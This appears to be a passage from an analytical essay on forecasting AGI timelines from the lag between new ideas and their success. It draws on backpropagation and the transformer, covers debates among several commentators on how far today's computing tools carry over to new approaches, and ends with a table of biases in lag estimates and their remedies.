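| 1970 | 2012 | 42 years |
| 1986 | 2012 | 26 years |
| 2005 | 2012 | 7 years |
| 2012 | 2017 | 5 years |

Moving the origin from 1986 back to 1950 adds 36 years to the lag without changing the arrival date. All the lags above five years include time spent waiting for hardware. A forecaster who averaged the lags for 1950, 1970 and 1986 would get 43 years and predict that an idea from 2026 would arrive in 2069. If today's computers are good enough for the idea, it would arrive five years later, in 2031. If computers won't be good enough until 2050, it would arrive that year, as would any other idea someone has before 2045.

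Neural networks may have had such a long lag partly because they improve so much with scale. As gwern explains, when computers are slow and data are scarce, researchers can get better results by building their own knowledge into a program. Methods that would eventually win then look worse than their rivals, so they attract little funding and come to look even less promising. This cycle ends only when hardware becomes so cheap that somebody with almost no funding can show undeniable results. Expert systems fit this account because they consisted of human knowledge, could run on the computers of their day, and reached regular commercial use after only 15 years.

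The account is hard to test, since nobody can rerun the century with an earlier discovery of backpropagation, and gwern offers it as an opinion in a draft, without measurements. Gwern also writes that, with the right techniques, researchers could have produced impressive demonstrations years earlier on supercomputers that already existed. But finding those techniques required many failed experiments, and supercomputer time was too expensive to use on failures. This complicates the account, because the year when computers were "powerful enough" depended partly on what people knew and how much they were willing to spend.

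Computing power probably explains much of backpropagation's long lag, but not all of it, and it didn't cause Linnainmaa's obscurity in the 1970s. Erdil and Besiroglu found that better algorithms reduced the computation needed for progress on ImageNet, so discovering them earlier would have allowed the same progress on slower computers and made the end date earlier. The end date also depends on the task. Banks were using small neural networks to detect fraud twenty years before AlexNet.

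### Which parts of an old lag still apply

Byrnes argued that a new idea could now develop faster than language models did. Researchers have more computing power and better software for nearly every step of training a large model, such as spreading the work across many machines, saving progress and monitoring the results. Far more people also know how to use that software.

In a comment on Bouchard's post, titotal objected that engineers have presumably tuned these tools to the current kind of AI. If a new approach works differently, much of the benefit could disappear and new bottlenecks could appear. titotal compared using today's tools to predict fast progress to arguing in 2020 that language models should be instantaneous because Google had put so much work into its search engine. Byrnes replied that search and "big data" did help, because companies had built general tools for running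 programs on many computers at once and AI researchers later relied on them. Some people already use JAX, a package designed for machine learning, for calculations that have nothing to do with neural networks. Bouchard accepted this for the general tools but doubted that software made for deep learning would be much use outside it.

Both positions are reasonable, and which one is right depends on how different the new idea is. Nearly everything carries over to a new neural network design, but much less carries over to an approach that doesn't run well on today's chips.

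Access to computers is a separate problem. Bouchard cites a common estimate that the human brain performs about a billion billion operations a second (an exaflop), roughly what each of the world's three fastest supercomputers could do in 2025. Large companies can afford that for a commercial product, but most researchers can't afford it to test an unproven idea. Byrnes thinks the brain needs much less computation than today's language models. If he is right, a small team could make a lot of progress before seeking funding. Estimates of the brain's computation vary so widely that neither view is a safe basis for a forecast.

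Alexander argues for a short lag because a leading laboratory could quickly give a new paradigm enough computing power, but he also says that these laboratories won't risk pursuing one while language models keep improving. A promising idea could therefore be neglected for years even though suitable computers exist. He expects the laboratories to change course within months if progress stalls, because they already have proposals to try. This assumes that the right proposal is among them and looks promising in a small trial, which neural networks often did not.

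A forecaster can deal with these arguments by splitting an old lag into parts and asking whether the cause of each part still exists. Backpropagation was obscure for 16 years, from 1970 to 1986, and then took another 26 to get from a persuasive demonstration to AlexNet. Obscurity is still possible, and may even be more likely when so much money goes to one approach. For most of the 26 years, computers were too slow and data were too scarce, so that part could be much shorter now. Replacing the 26 years with the transformer's five gives a total lag of 21 years, so an idea conceived in 2026 would arrive in 2047. An idea from 2010 that has its first impressive result in 2026 would arrive in 2031.

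These dates come from two cases, so they are only an illustration. They show how Byrnes and Bouchard could both be partly right. The full lag from the first paper can still be decades, even though the part after an impressive result has become short.

### If current methods are enough

If language models and their successors can reach AGI through further improvements to existing methods, none of these lags applies, and the forecaster would instead look at how quickly the models are improving.

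Opinion is divided on whether scaling will lead to AGI. Alexander wrote in May 2026 that language models still seemed to get better with scale, and that extrapolating this progress is the best way to forecast AI. Bouchard thinks general intelligence requires the ability to learn quickly from little data, and that scaling won't provide it, however many separate skills a model acquires. Bouchard's post dates from November 2025, so its examples of what models can't do need checking against newer models. Marcus replied to an earlier essay by Alexander in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, and his answer was "Probably so."

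A comment under *how i hope the ea community will respond to the ai bubble* cites a figure that 76% of experts think the current paradigm is unlikely to lead to AGI. The commenter points out that most experts could hold that view and still put the chance at 10% or more. The 76% is a share of experts, so it does not imply that the chance is 24%.

Someone who thinks current methods have a 5% chance of producing AGI by 2032 must put the overall chance at 5% or higher, however long new ideas take to develop. Development lags can therefore support a figure as low as Bouchard's, below 0.1%, only for someone who has already ruled out current methods on other grounds.

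### Distortions and their remedies

The effects in the table are for a forecast that assumes AGI needs an idea beyond current methods.

| Distortion | Effect on the forecast | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Dating past ideas from distant precursors | Too late | Date every idea from the same kind of event |
| Dating past ideas from the papers that made them famous | Too early for an idea that may face obscurity | Count from the first full statement of the method |
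| Researching the origins of old ideas more thoroughly than those of new ones | Too early, because lags seem to shrink | Research all origins equally |
| Ending lags at widespread use when the forecast is about AGI's existence | Too late | End them at a convincing demonstration |
| Ending lags at the first narrow use | Too early | Require success on a hard and general task |
| Leaving out failed ideas | Chance of success too high | Estimate the success fraction separately |
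| Leaving out unfinished ideas | Too early | Follow a forward cohort and allow for censoring |
| Choosing ideas that are famous for having waited | Too late | Choose ideas by a rule that ignores how they turned out |
| Ignoring the wait for the idea | Too early if nobody has had it | Estimate that wait separately |
| Treating an existing idea as new | Usually too late | Use its age, and drop the lags it has already outlasted |
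| Treating the gap between breakthroughs as a development lag | Too early | Add the time needed for development |
| Applying one idea's chance of success to the whole field | Too late | Combine the chances of all the candidates |
| Treating parallel ideas as independent | Usually too early | Include the obstacles they share |
| Applying lags from a time of slow computers to a time of fast ones | Too late | Keep only the parts of the lag whose causes remain |
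| Assuming that today's computers and tools will suit any new idea | Too early | Ask what the idea would need that does not yet exist |
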